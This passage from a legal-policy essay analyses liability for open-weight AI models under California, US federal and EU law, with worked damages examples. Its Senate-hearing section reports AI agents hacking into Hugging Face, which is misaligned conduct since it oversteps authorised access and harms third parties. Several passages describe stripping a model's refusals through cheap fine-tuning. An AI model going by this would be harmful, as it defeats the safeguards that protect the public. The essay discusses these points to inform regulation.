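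Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill for reasons other than these complaints. He objected that it did not account for whether anyone was using a model in a high-risk setting, according to the Washington Examiner's *Newsom vetos ‘well-intentioned’ AI safety bill* (2024). He also wrote that focusing on the most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", according to KTVU's *Gov. Newsom vetoed these California bills*. The veto is therefore weak evidence that California rejected liability for derivatives.

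### What California has enacted

California has since changed one rule that applies to both open and closed models. Assembly Bill 316, now *Civil Code section 1714.46* (Public.Law), took effect on January 1, 2026. It bars anyone who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly caused harm from arguing in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The Assembly passed the final version 78 to 0 (LegiScan, *CA AB316*).

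AB 316 would rarely decide a case about a modified open model, because a developer that released weights would usually blame the person who modified or misused the model rather than the model itself. The law expressly lets defendants present evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault.

In California, a developer can save a lot of money by shifting blame to someone who cannot pay. Each defendant can be required to pay all of a victim's economic losses, such as medical bills and lost income, but owes only its own share of non-economic losses, such as grief. In *Weidenfeller v. Star & Garter* (1991), a jury put 75% of the blame on a man who attacked a customer in a bar's parking lot and 20% on the bar. An appeals court held that the bar's payment for non-economic losses should reflect its 20% share.

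Suppose the family of the patient who died in the hospital attack lost $1 million in income and suffered $3 million in non-economic harm. If a jury assigned 80% of the blame to the unidentified attacker and 20% to the developer, the developer would owe the full $1 million plus 20% of the $3 million, or $1.6 million. The family could not realistically collect the other $2.4 million.

California has also enacted an auditing law that began as a possible safe harbour, a rule that protects defendants who meet certain conditions. LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813* summarises an earlier version, which included a legal presumption that could have protected developers of certified models in lawsuits. Newsom signed a weaker version on September 9, 2026. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a state agency will approve independent organisations that assess AI risks, but developers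 do not have to use them. In a lawsuit over harm from the "development, modification, or use" of a model, an audit that met the law's standards is relevant but not conclusive.

An audit could therefore help either side. A clean audit of a model's behaviour after hostile retraining would be good evidence that the developer had been careful, while an audit that missed the danger of such retraining would be weaker evidence. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the office of its sponsor, Senator McNerney, but the agency has until January 2028 to set the criteria for approving auditors.

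Texas has a narrow safe harbour. Under the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, a defendant is not liable merely because another person used its AI system in a way the Act prohibits. This protection applies only to suits the state brings under the Act, which mostly concern AI built for harmful purposes, so it would not stop a victim from suing a developer for negligence.

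### The AI LEAD Act

The most detailed federal liability bill is the U.S. Congress' *AI LEAD Act* (2025), which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced that September. It would let victims sue AI developers in federal court for careless design, inadequate warnings or broken promises about a product. Developers would also be strictly liable for defects that made a system unreasonably dangerous in reasonably foreseeable use or misuse. The bill treats every AI system as a product and doesn't limit these claims to commercial suppliers, so a university that gave away weights could be liable too. Victims could also claim for purely financial losses.

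The bill would make a person who deploys a model liable as a developer if they substantially modified it. But a change counts as substantial only if it was "not authorized or reasonably anticipated by the developer" and altered the model's purpose, function or design. Removing an open model's safeguards would often not count, because a licence such as Apache 2.0 authorises any change and developers can anticipate this one. The original developer would then have trouble blaming the modification, and the modifier would not be liable on this ground.

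Other provisions of the bill could also make the modifier liable. The bill defines a developer as anyone who designs an AI system, and defines design to include fine-tuning, so a person who retrained a model could be a developer even without substantially modifying it. Someone who intentionally misused a model contrary to its intended use would also be liable if the misuse proximately caused the harm. The hospital's attacker clearly fits this description, but a hobbyist who only uploaded the altered model might not.

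The bill would also make developers' licence terms unenforceable if they waived a victim's rights or unreasonably limited liability. This would probably defeat most of the disclaimer in the MIT licence. By contrast, *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), an article by the law firm Dickinson Wright, reports that a major AI provider has rewritten its terms to make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes.

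Many leading open models come from China, so the rules on foreign developers could matter more than those on modification. A foreign developer would have to appoint an agent in the United States to receive legal papers before making a product available there. If it did not, the Attorney General could ask a court to stop it from deploying the product. Such an order would have little effect on weights that Americans had already copied.

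Under the bill, whoever deployed the model can also be liable to the same extent as the developer if the developer is insolvent or outside the court's reach. An American clinic that built a diagnostic tool on a Chinese model might have to pay for harm caused by a flaw the Chinese company created. The clinic could try to recover the money from the company, but would face the same obstacles as the victim. This rule would give businesses a strong reason to check who made a free model before using it.

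The bill would apply to any suit filed after it became law, even if the harmful conduct had happened earlier. A closed developer could withdraw an old model, but a developer that had published its weights could face new claims over copies it could not recall.

The bill was still at the introduction stage in late August 2026, according to PolicyRisk. A broader AI bill from the Office of Senator Blackburn contains a title with nearly the same headings. Any bill that Congress has not passed by the end of its term in January 2027 will lapse.

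### The RISE Act

Senator Cynthia Lummis's bill, the *RISE Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025), would make developers immune from civil claims over errors their AI made when a licensed professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, used it to serve a client. The immunity would not apply if the developer had acted recklessly or deliberately. To qualify, the developer would first have to publish a model card, the main instructions that shape the model's behaviour, and documentation of its known limits.

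A developer of an open model could meet these conditions fairly easily, because they require it to publish documents, not to control the model. If it discovered a serious new failure, it would have 30 days to update its documents, but it would not have to fix copies that other people had downloaded. The bill also counts people who modify or distribute models under their own brand as developers. Suppose a company retrained an open model to diagnose rare diseases, and a doctor relied on the model's mistaken advice. If both the original developer and the company had published the required documents, the patient could probably sue only the doctor.

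This arrangement makes more sense when the doctor could have spotted the error than when the error came from a hidden flaw in the retrained model. The immunity would not apply to the hospital attack, because the attacker was not a professional serving a client and the model did what he wanted. The bill was in committee in mid-2026, according to PolicySoup's *RISE Act of 2025*.

### The senators' proposal on AI agents

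In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, hacked into Hugging Face. At a Senate hearing on AI agents on September 30, senators from both parties called for civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced AI (Grande, 2026, *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*). Senator Hawley argued that AI companies should face the same liability as other manufacturers, but the hearing ended without agreement on what to do next (Krishnan, 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*).

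The next day, Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act. MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* reports that the bill would apply federal hacking law to people who knowingly run an agent that recklessly causes damage. A developer would be liable if it knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack and failed to add reasonable safeguards. Congress had not passed the bill by November 9, according to Dickinson Wright.

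If this rule had applied to the hospital attack, the family would have had a simple argument about knowledge, because the developer's tests showed that its model was good at finding software flaws. The parties would have disputed whether refusals that users can remove count as a reasonable safeguard. If they do not, the family could have argued that the developer should have kept the weights private. The developer might also have argued that it published only a model, and that the attacker built the agent by connecting it to other software.

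A week later, Representative Lori Trahan proposed the CLAIM Act in the House, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). People hurt by someone else's use of an open model are usually third parties. *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* (Grande, 2026) described the proposal as draft legislation. The White House also prefers lawsuits to new regulation, though experts doubt that current law covers agents that act on their own (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*).

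### Safety rules that treat open models differently

Some proposed safety rules would affect open developers more than closed ones, even though they don't address damages. One federal bill would require developers of the largest models to let the government evaluate those models. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, the bill would forbid any deployment, including an open-source release, unless the developer complied.

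Rules about shutting models down are harder for open developers to meet. The AI Kill Switch Act, which two House members introduced in July 2026, would require developers of advanced AI to keep a way to suspend or shut down their systems, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). If courts applied this duty to downloaded copies, it would amount to a ban on releasing weights. An analysis by the California State Assembly describes a milder rule in a committee version of a state frontier AI bill, which would have made developers disclose whether they could shut down a model under their control but would not have required them to keep that ability.

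*The Frontier Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026) could also subject developers who modify open models to audits. The bill would apply to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting the original training and any later fine-tuning by a developer. It is unclear whether a company that fine-tuned someone else's open model would have to count the operations used in the original training. If it did, even a small modification of a frontier model could pass the threshold, though the audit requirements also depend on a company's revenue and resources.

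In September, senators were separately negotiating a federal duty of care to prevent catastrophic risks. The measure would also stop states from enforcing their own laws on some of those risks, according to CNA's *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*. If Congress passed it, a state might be unable to bring back a bill like SB 1047.

### The European Union's Product Liability Directive

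Directive 2024/2853 replaces the 1985 European product liability rules, which did not mention software. Under the new Directive, software is a product whether people download it or use it online, and AI developers count as manufacturers. Files containing a machine's instructions for making an object are also products, so the Directive could cover a file for a 3D-printed gun if it was supplied commercially.

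The Directive's introduction says that information, such as an e-book or "mere source code", is not a product. A releaser might argue that weights are only information. But people download weights to run them, and a court could treat them as software or as a component of a larger AI system.

Liability under the Directive is strict, but an injured person must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused them damage. A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Only individuals can claim, so the app company that lost customers after the house fire would get nothing. Individuals can claim only for certain harms, including death, injury and damage to property they do not use solely for work.

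Courts can also make it easier for victims to prove their claims. A court can order a manufacturer to disclose what it knows, and can presume that the product was defective if the manufacturer refuses. If a case is so technical that the victim would have excessive difficulty proving a defect or its effects, the court can presume either once the victim shows it is likely. This would help someone injured by a model whose workings nobody fully understands, but they would still have to identify the model.

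### When free software is exempt

The Directive does not apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied "outside the course of ...". Supply is commercial if the supplier charges for the software, or takes personal data in exchange and uses it for anything other than improving the software's security or compatibility. Uploading the software to a public site is not commercial in itself, so a university that publishes a model for research would usually be exempt.

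A company that gives away weights to attract customers for paid hosting is harder to classify. The Directive treats free supply as commercial if it happens in the course of a business, so a court could well decide that the Directive covers this company. Ramakrishnan makes a similar distinction in American products liability law, but European victims would have a written rule to rely on.

The software must also be free and open-source, which the Directive describes as software that anyone may use, modify and redistribute, and whose source code is openly shared. Many open-weight models come without their training code or data, and some licences restrict large companies. So even a non-commercial releaser might not qualify for the exemption, although it could still argue that it never placed a product on the market.

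If a business builds a free, non-commercial model into a product, the business is liable for defects in the model and the model's creator is not. A volunteer therefore does not have to pay for harm from a company's use of the model, and the victim can still sue the company that profited from it.

### When the modifier becomes the manufacturer

A person who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then supplies or uses it commercially, counts as the manufacturer of the modified version. A modification is substantial if product safety law treats it as such. Where no such rule exists, the modification must both change the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer did not foresee in its risk assessment, and create a new hazard or increase the risk.

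This creates the same difficulty as the AI LEAD Act. If a developer tests what happens when someone removes its model's refusals, it has foreseen that change, so the person who removes them might not become a manufacturer. That person would be more likely to become one if the developer skipped the test. Skipping it would not necessarily benefit the developer, however, because the developer would remain liable for any defect that existed when it released the weights.

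Gomes (2026) writes in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that those who deploy modified models bear product liability under the Directive. This is true of many businesses, but it is too broad. Someone who removes a model's safeguards as a hobby and uploads the result for free is not acting commercially, and a business that only uses a modified model has not necessarily manufactured it.

Control also affects how long a manufacturer is responsible for its product's safety. A manufacturer can normally defend itself by showing that a defect probably arose after the product reached the market, but not if the defect came from software, updates or a lack of security updates that was still within its control. A closed developer controls its model for as long as it offers the service. A developer that published weights can argue that its control ended at release, though it would still be responsible for flaws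 present at that point.

The developer's best technical defence would be weak. It lets manufacturers escape liability if scientific knowledge at the time was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect. But developers already know that users can remove safeguards, and the defence does not cover known defects that manufacturers cannot fix.

### Contracts, foreign developers and national law

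A manufacturer cannot use a contract to limit its liability to an injured person under the Directive, so a licence's disclaimer would not defeat such a claim. Businesses can still agree among themselves who will ultimately bear the cost.

If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the victim can sue its European importer or authorised representative. This works for shipped machines, but people can download a Chinese model directly from an American host without any importer. A victim would then need another European defendant, such as a company that had built the model into its product. When nobody is liable or the liable party is insolvent, EU countries may compensate victims from public schemes, but the Directive does not require them to create any.

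EU countries had until 9 December 2026 to write the Directive into national law. Germany's government, for example, approved a draft law in December 2025 and sent it to parliament. Delays matter because a victim generally cannot rely directly on a directive against a private company. In *Faccini Dori v. Recreb* (1994), an Italian woman wanted to cancel a correspondence course under a consumer directive that Italy had not yet implemented. The EU's Court of Justice held that she could not use the directive against the company, but that national courts had to interpret existing law in line with it as far as possible.

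Countries generally cannot make their rules stricter or more lenient than the Directive, so those rules should be broadly similar once they have implemented it. The rules for negligence claims still vary by country. The European Commission proposed rules in 2022 to make such claims easier in AI cases but abandoned them in 2025.

### The AI Act's rules for open models

The EU's AI Act regulates AI developers but does not give victims a right to damages. It requires providers of general-purpose models to document them for regulators and for businesses that build on them. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from these documentation duties if they publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use. They must still have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of their training data.

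In guidelines published in July 2025, the Commission interpreted the exemption narrowly. A model does not qualify if the provider charges for access or if its licence restricts use by companies above a certain size. Meta's Llama models would not qualify because their licence restricts use by the largest companies.

The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk, those capable enough to cause serious harm across the EU. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its developer used more than 10^25 operations to train it, one-tenth of SB 1047's threshold. The provider of such a model must test it, protect it against cyberattacks, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. Publishing the weights does not remove any of these duties. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers that ignore them.

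Someone who modifies a model becomes a provider only if they use more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. For a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations, a third is about 6.7 × 10^25, over twice SB 1047's threshold. Gomes objects that the most dangerous modifications need almost no computing power. He cites an experiment in which researchers undermined the safety training of a closed OpenAI model by training it on ten examples through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, for less than $0.20.

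It would be hard to close this gap by lowering the threshold. A rule that covered every ten-example modification would apply to thousands of hobbyists, and criminals would ignore it. The Act instead makes the original provider assess systemic risks before release, so the gap matters most for models too small to count as systemic. The Act could also help some victims indirectly, because the Product Liability Directive presumes that a product is defective if it broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent the harm that occurred. A victim could argue that the AI Act's duties are such rules, but courts have not yet decided this.

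### How the rules compare

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Does the original developer answer for a modified model? | Does the modifier answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US negligence law | In force, but untested for released weights | Possibly, if the misuse was foreseeable and the developer was careless | Yes, if careless |
| SB 1047 | Vetoed in 2024 | Yes, to the state, for most modifications | Only after retraining with at least 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost above $10 million |
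| AB 316 | In force in California | Leaves the existing rules in place, but bars the excuse that the AI acted alone | Same |
| SB 813 | Signed; in effect from January 2027 | An audit counts as evidence but gives no immunity | Same |
| AI LEAD Act | Introduced; still pending in August | Usually, because developers can anticipate most modifications | If they designed, substantially modified or intentionally misused the model |
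| RISE Act | In committee in mid-2026 | Not for errors in professional use, if it published the required documents | Same immunity |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Announced in October; not law by November 9 | If it knew of hacking ability and lacked reasonable safeguards | If they knowingly ran an agent that recklessly caused damage |
| Product Liability Directive | Applies to products marketed after 9 December 2026 | Yes, for defects present at release, unless the release was free, open-source and non-commercial | If the modification was substantial and commercial |
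| AI Act | Duties for general-purpose models in force | Only to regulators | Only to regulators, after using over a third of the original computing power |

### One release under three sets of rules

Suppose a company uses 2 × 10^26 operations, costing $150 million, to train a model that is good at finding software flaws. In January 2027 it publishes the weights for free under Apache 2.0 and also sells paid hosting. It never tests how the model behaves after hostile retraining. A hobbyist spends $300 removing the model's refusals and uploads the result. An unidentified attacker uses that copy to shut down a hospital's computers, and a patient dies.

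If the hospital is in California, the patient's family can sue the company for negligence. The family must persuade the court that the company owed the patient a duty, that a careful developer would have tested retrained copies, and that the results would have changed the company's decision to publish. If the family wins, its losses are the same as before, and the jury again puts 20% of the blame on the company, the company owes $1.6 million. The family can also sue the hobbyist but is unlikely to collect much.

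If Newsom had signed SB 1047, the attorney general could have sued the company as well. The model exceeds both thresholds, and the hobbyist's $300 is far too little to transfer responsibility. The company broke the bill's rules by failing to test for modifications. If the state could show that this failure caused the death, a court could impose a penalty of up to $15 million, which is 10% of $150 million. The penalty would go to the state, so the family would still need its negligence claim unless the court also ordered damages. If a rival company had instead spent $12 million retraining the model with 4 × 10^25 operations, it would have become a developer with its own duties.

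Now suppose the hospital is in France. The Directive probably covers the company because it published the weights to promote its paid service. It does not make the hobbyist a manufacturer, because he acted outside any business. The family would struggle to prove a defect. People are entitled to expect a product to be safe in foreseeable use, including misuse that is "not unreasonable under the circumstances", but using a model to attack a hospital hardly fits that description. If a court did find the model defective, the Directive would not let the company reduce its liability on the ground that a third party carried out the attack.

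The family might therefore have to rely on French fault law, which, like negligence law in California, requires proof of carelessness. The family would have an easier claim if a malfunction had caused the patient's death. For example, if a French company had built the model into a triage tool that wrongly sent the patient home, the family could claim against that company without proving carelessness. It could also claim against the developer if the flaw was already in the weights.

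## Would more liability push developers toward open release or away from it?

More liability would push a developer toward open release only if publishing the weights reduced the damages it expected to pay. Even then, the developer would publish only if that saving exceeded the income it lost by no longer selling access. Nobody knows whether there would be a saving, or how large it would be, because no American court appears to have ruled on harm done with released weights.

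### Comparing the expected damages

A developer with a finished model can sell access to it, publish the weights or withhold it. Let h be the harm the developer should expect the model to cause, and let a be the share of that harm it would have to pay for. Both depend on the type of release, so h_c and a_c stand for a closed release and h_o and a_o for an open one. The developer expects to pay a_c × h_c in damages if it sells access and a_o × h_o if it publishes. If it withholds the model, it pays nothing and earns nothing. Higher liability therefore favours publishing over selling access only if:

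a_o × h_o < a_c × h_c

Suppose a closed release would cause $50 million in expected harm, and the developer would pay for 80% of it, or $40 million. An open release would cause $150 million in expected harm, because the developer could not cut off people who misused the model. But victims would have more trouble winning their cases, so the developer would pay for only 20%, or $30 million. Open release would save the developer $10 million in damages, which would change its decision only if it lost less than $10 million in income by releasing openly.

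That decision would increase expected harm by $100 million, and the part victims bear themselves would rise from $10 million to $120 million.

If the developer had to pay for 30% of the harm from an open release, it would owe $45 million, $5 million more than if it sold access, so liability would push it away from publishing. The developer would owe the same either way if its share of the harm from an open release, a_o, were just under 27%. Publishing triples the harm in this example, so it reduces what the developer owes only if it cuts the developer's share to less than a third of what it would be if it sold access.

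The effect of more liability also depends on what lawmakers change. If they doubled all damages, the developer in the first example would expect to pay $80 million for a closed release and $60 million for an open one, so the expected savings from publishing would double to $20 million. But a law can change the developer's share of damages for one type of release and not the other. SB 1047 would have raised a_o by keeping the original developer responsible for most modified copies. A law that applied only to companies running AI services would raise a_c and make publishing more attractive.

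### Why a releaser might pay a small share

Nobel and colleagues suggest that the most irreversible kind of openness may carry the least legal risk, which would mean that a_o is low. There are several reasons to expect a low a_o.

A developer that releases its model's weights has no logs that a court could order it to hand over, and it never learns who its users are, so victims cannot accuse it of ignoring a particular customer's plans. If someone has modified the model, a jury may put most of the blame on that person, even if nobody can find them. A developer that gives its model away without a commercial motive can probably avoid products liability.

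A closed developer also keeps making decisions that victims can criticise. If it receives a warning in March and does nothing until June, the delay may be further negligence. A developer that releases its weights can publish a warning or an improved version, but it cannot be blamed for failing to suspend a user's account, because it has no accounts to suspend.

According to Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, the designers of ridesharing services chose their business model partly to limit their liability, so AI developers might plausibly respond to a legal advantage too. But ridesharing companies could still charge for every trip, while a developer that publishes its weights lets customers use the model without paying it.

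### Why a releaser might pay a large share

Publishing weights is a single, deliberate act, so a victim's lawyer can ask who approved the release and what they knew, rather than search through years of decisions about monitoring and account bans. The developer of a frontier model is also easy to identify and usually has money. In California, the developer could have to pay all of a victim's economic losses if the person who modified the model could not pay.

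The developer's inability to fix released copies could also count against it. Ramakrishnan thinks a developer that defended releasing a dangerous model by saying it had no way to reduce the danger would invite punitive damages, which courts add to punish especially bad conduct. The developer could then even pay more than 100% of the cost of the harm.

Giving a model away would not necessarily protect its developer from liability. Choi argues that donors must take ordinary care, and *Open Shouldn't Mean Exempt* (Atkinson, 2025) also opposes special treatment for open-source generative AI.

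Negligence law may not cover the decision to publish a model at all. Weil argues that negligence concerns the precautions people take during an activity, not whether they should have started it. If he is right, a developer that took every available precaution could publish a very dangerous model without being negligent. Ramakrishnan disagrees. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), a case about a diet drug, the Pennsylvania Supreme Court held that a company can be negligent for selling a drug that is too harmful for anyone to use. Similarly, in *Bolton v. Stone* (1951), a case about a woman hit by a cricket ball, a judge in Britain's highest court wrote that if a ground is too dangerous for cricket, "it should not be played there at all".

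Ramakrishnan has the better reading of these cases, but the cases don't guarantee that a victim would win. Judges can still rule that a company owed no duty of care if the victim is in effect arguing that nobody should make the product. An open release is easier to challenge in court when the developer could have offered the same model more safely, such as by selling access.

The answer may also differ between accidents and deliberate misuse. The tenant who followed bad wiring advice knows which model gave it and may still have the conversation on their computer, so a_o could be almost as high as a_c. But opening the model might not increase this kind of harm much. In a cyberattack, the victim may never learn which model the attacker used, so a_o is lower, but losing control of the model could increase the expected harm many times over. So neither type of harm necessarily favours open release.

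### How negligence could reverse the push

Ramakrishnan argues that negligence restrains risky open releases better than strict liability does, and the earlier figures show how. Suppose victims could prove the model's role in 80% of the harm from a closed release but only 20% of the harm from an open one. Under strict liability they would need to prove little else, so the developer would again expect to pay $40 million for a closed release or $30 million for an open one.

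Under negligence, victims must also show that the developer was careless. If they had a 25% chance of showing this after a closed release, the developer would expect to pay 25% of $40 million, or $10 million. With the same 25% chance after an open release, it would expect to pay $7.5 million, so publishing would still be cheaper. But if a court was more suspicious of the decision to publish and the chance was 50%, the developer would expect to pay $15 million, and negligence would push it toward selling access.

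Negligence liability favours open release only if the chance of proving carelessness afterwards is below one in three. The chance might well be that high for a developer that published a dangerous model without a good reason, but it might be lower if the model would help many people defend their systems. Negligence could then favour publishing, though the release might also be worth the risk.

Strong evidence of carelessness can also help victims prove causation. Ramakrishnan notes that juries usually decide carelessness and causation together, and that judges often accept weaker proof of causation when the defendant's fault is clear. A reckless release could therefore increase the 20% as well as the chance of proving carelessness.

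### The incentive not to find out

A developer can also reduce its expected damages by avoiding evidence of danger, which is why Ramakrishnan warns that liability discourages developers from investigating and disclosing risks. Safety tests can help a company show that it was careful, but proof that it knew of a risk can lead to punitive damages, and publishing the results may hurt its reputation.

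Manufacturers of cars, chemicals and other risky products have similar incentives, but regulators can make them test their products and report hazards. Ramakrishnan thinks the problem is worse in AI because no comparable regulatory system exists and developers have most of the expertise and information needed to understand the risks.

Open release could make it easier for a developer to stay ignorant of its model's dangers. A closed developer keeps receiving logs and complaints that may reveal new dangers, whether or not it wants them. A developer that releases its model's weights and never tests how the model behaves after hostile retraining may learn very little about what attackers can do with it.

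Replacing negligence with strict liability would not solve this problem. Victims would no longer need to prove carelessness to receive compensation, but evidence of it could still bring punitive damages and larger awards for pain and suffering. Evidence that the model caused harm would also cost the developer more under strict liability, because it might be all a victim needed to win.

Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures could impose extra damages on developers that failed to investigate or disclose harm, or that did not hire independent evaluators. After a catastrophe, they could also penalise a developer for omitting a safety measure that a comparable developer had used and that might have prevented the harm. OpenAI's hostile retraining of gpt-oss could then become a standard for other companies that publish weights. But he doubts such penalties would be enough, and wants regulators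 to require developers to investigate risks before anyone is hurt.

### A formal model of openness rules

*A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) uses game theory to study how a developer responds when open models are exempt from some regulatory costs. The EU AI Act, for example, exempts open models from documentation duties.

The game has two players. The generalist has already trained a general-purpose model, and the specialist can adapt it for a particular use. Before they act, a regulator announces a threshold, θ, on a scale of openness from 0 to 1. The generalist must pay a penalty, p, if its model is less open than the threshold. This penalty represents the cost of meeting the rules for closed models. The players then take three steps:

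1. The generalist and the specialist bargain over how to divide the revenue.
2. The generalist chooses how open to make the model. At 0 it does not release the model, and at 1 it publishes every component without restrictions.
3. The specialist decides whether to use the model and how much to improve it.

Greater openness makes the model cheaper for the specialist to improve. It also improves the generalist's reputation and saves it the cost of running the model for customers. But the generalist loses revenue from access and has to spend more to document the model and prepare it for release.

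The generalist will open the model as far as the threshold only if the penalty exceeds the net cost of doing so:

p > θ × (δα₁ + α₀ − εα₁ − cα₁)

Here α₀ is the original AI model's performance and α₁ is its performance after the specialist improves it. In the economic model, each unit of performance earns one unit of revenue. The generalist's share of the revenue from a closed model is δ, its reputational gain from openness is ε, and the cost of running the AI model is c. The four terms in brackets are the revenue the generalist loses, the cost of preparing the release, the reputation it gains and the running costs it saves.

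The original model's performance matters so much because a better model earns more revenue but gains no more from the specialist's work. In the paper's equations, the specialist adds at most half a unit of performance, however good the original is. That could double the performance of a model that starts at 0.5, but would improve one that starts at 5 by only 10%. The developer of the stronger model would give up a lot of revenue for a small improvement.

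For example, suppose the threshold is 0.5, the generalist would keep all the revenue from a closed model, its reputational gain is 0.15 and the running cost is 0.01. The formula gives a minimum penalty of about 0.51 for the model that starts at 0.5 and 4.65 for the one that starts at 5, so the penalty must be about nine times as large before the developer of the stronger model would open it.

Below that level, the generalist keeps the model closed and pays the penalty as a business expense. The generalist and the specialist can both end up poorer without the model becoming any more open. If the penalty and the threshold are both very high, the generalist may not release the model at all. For a weak model, the right rule can make both better off, because the specialist improves the model enough to increase total revenue. For a stronger model, a rule that makes it more open mainly transfers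 revenue from the generalist to the specialist.

The paper supports part of the case for doubting that liability will lead developers to release frontier models openly, since it shows why the legal savings may be too small to change the plans of a company with a valuable service. But it does not model tort law, because it leaves out victims, harm and courts. The developer of a closed model pays the same penalty whether the model is harmless or dangerous, while the developer of an open model that meets the threshold pays nothing.

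Applying the model to tort would mean replacing the penalty with the difference between expected damages from a closed release and an open one. That difference could be negative, and the law would then discourage openness. Unlike a fixed penalty, damages would also probably increase with an AI model's abilities. If they grew faster than revenue, and developers who released openly paid a small enough share of them, liability might lead the developer of a very capable model to release it openly after all. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that they leave out safety risks and competition between several general-purpose developers.

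### The argument that liability discourages openness

Other researchers predict that liability would drive developers away from open release. Stanford HAI's *Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models* (2023) argues that a rule can harm open developers more than closed ones even if it applies equally to both. If a law made developers liable for what people produced with modified versions of their models, closed developers could watch for dangerous modifications and stop them, but open developers could not.

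Ben Brooks makes a similar argument in AI Frontiers. He says California, New York, Rhode Island, Massachusetts and Vermont have considered codifying or expanding developers' liability for other people's misuse or modification of their models. Closed developers could adapt to uncertain rules more easily because they control who uses their models and how. Open developers would have to decide whether to release a model before knowing what strangers would do with it or what a court would consider reasonable.

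Uncertainty could discourage a company from publishing weights even when the expected damages are lower than those from selling access. A cautious company might accept a fairly predictable $40 million in damages from selling access rather than a 1% chance of $3 billion from publishing, although the expected cost of publishing is only $30 million. It could also stop selling access if the damages began to rise, but it could not withdraw published weights.

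Dean Ball, who writes Hyperdimensional, thinks liability gives companies only a weak incentive to prevent catastrophes, because managers tend to avoid thinking about such extreme costs. Suppose an open release carried $150 million in expected harm, $100 million of it from unlikely catastrophes, and the developer would have to pay for 30% of all harm. The developer should expect to pay $45 million, but a manager who ignored the catastrophes would count only $15 million. That manager would think publishing was much cheaper than selling access, even though it was not.

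Stanford HAI and Brooks may be compatible with the view that open release offers an escape from liability. The Stanford brief warns about proposed laws that would make developers responsible for modified models, which would raise a_o. The escape argument mostly concerns existing tort law, under which victims may have trouble proving their claims. Open release could therefore be the cheaper choice today and the more expensive one if a legislature passed such a law.

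The R Street Institute's *Mapping the Open-Source AI Debate* recommends liability shields for open-source AI that vary with the level of risk. A shield would lower a_o. This would protect useful releases of models that could do little damage, with little loss to victims. But the same shield would reward a developer for publishing a model that became much more dangerous once the developer lost control of it, so the way lawmakers defined the risk levels would matter a great deal.

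Stanford HAI also wants policymakers to consider marginal risk, meaning the harm an open model adds to what people could already do with closed models or older technology. In 2023 it found little evidence of marginal risk in many areas, though it considered the evidence stronger for sexual images of children and intimate images made without consent. That assessment is too old to settle how dangerous current models are. The argument about unequal burdens does not depend on the level of marginal risk, because a closed developer still has ways of limiting its liability that an open one lacks.

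### Who gains from giving models away

Companies that publish models for free often expect to make money in other ways. A company that rents out computing power, for example, benefits when good models cost nothing, because customers can spend more on the computers that run them. Others hope to sell support, hosting or a more capable closed model. A company might also publish a model to weaken a rival that charges for access, or to avoid depending on that rival.

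Another motive is to become the supplier that others build on. In *Asserting American Leadership in Open Source AI*, Ramaswamy and Perault (2026) argue that the next stage of competition will partly depend on who provides the best platform for building models. Startups and researchers can modify open tools cheaply, so the companies that supply those tools could gain lasting influence. Ramaswamy and Perault published this argument through Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies, so they have a commercial reason to favour it. Their argument still plausibly explains why a company would give up sales now for a stronger position later.

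These motives determine which developers a change in liability could affect. The table shows four hypothetical developers. Each would expect to pay $40 million in damages if it sold access. If it published the weights instead, it would expect to pay $30 million if it had to pay for 20% of the harm, or $45 million if it had to pay for 30%.

| Developer | Income from selling access | Gain from publishing | Choice without liability | Choice if releasers pay 20% | Choice if releasers pay 30% |
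|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market leader | $500 million | $60 million | Sells access | Sells access | Sells access |
| Follower with modest sales | $70 million | $65 million | Sells access | Publishes | Sells access |
| Cloud company | $50 million | $80 million | Publishes | Publishes | Publishes |
| Small laboratory | $20 million | $35 million | Publishes | Publishes | Withholds |

The market leader would not give up $440 million in income to save $10 million in damages. The cloud company gains so much from publishing that it would publish under either share. Only the follower switches from selling access to publishing, because it would lose just $5 million in income by doing so. The small laboratory responds as Stanford HAI and Brooks fear, withholding a model under a higher share that it would otherwise have published. A laboratory too poor to pay the damages might publish anyway.

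The escape argument is therefore most convincing for companies that earn little from access and least convincing for those with the most capable models. Brooks expects that only companies with other lucrative businesses may be able to give away frontier models without a direct return, and perhaps only temporarily. These companies also have money that victims could claim, and their commercial motives make products liability more likely to apply.

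Liability may also change what a closed developer offers. Ramakrishnan suggests a company might avoid consumer chatbots and sell to businesses instead, because some consumers have mental health problems that increase the risk of harm. It could also train its model to refuse more questions about medicine doses. For a market leader, either change would probably cost far less than publishing the weights. More liability could therefore make closed models more restricted without leading to any new open ones.

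### Rivals that would publish anyway

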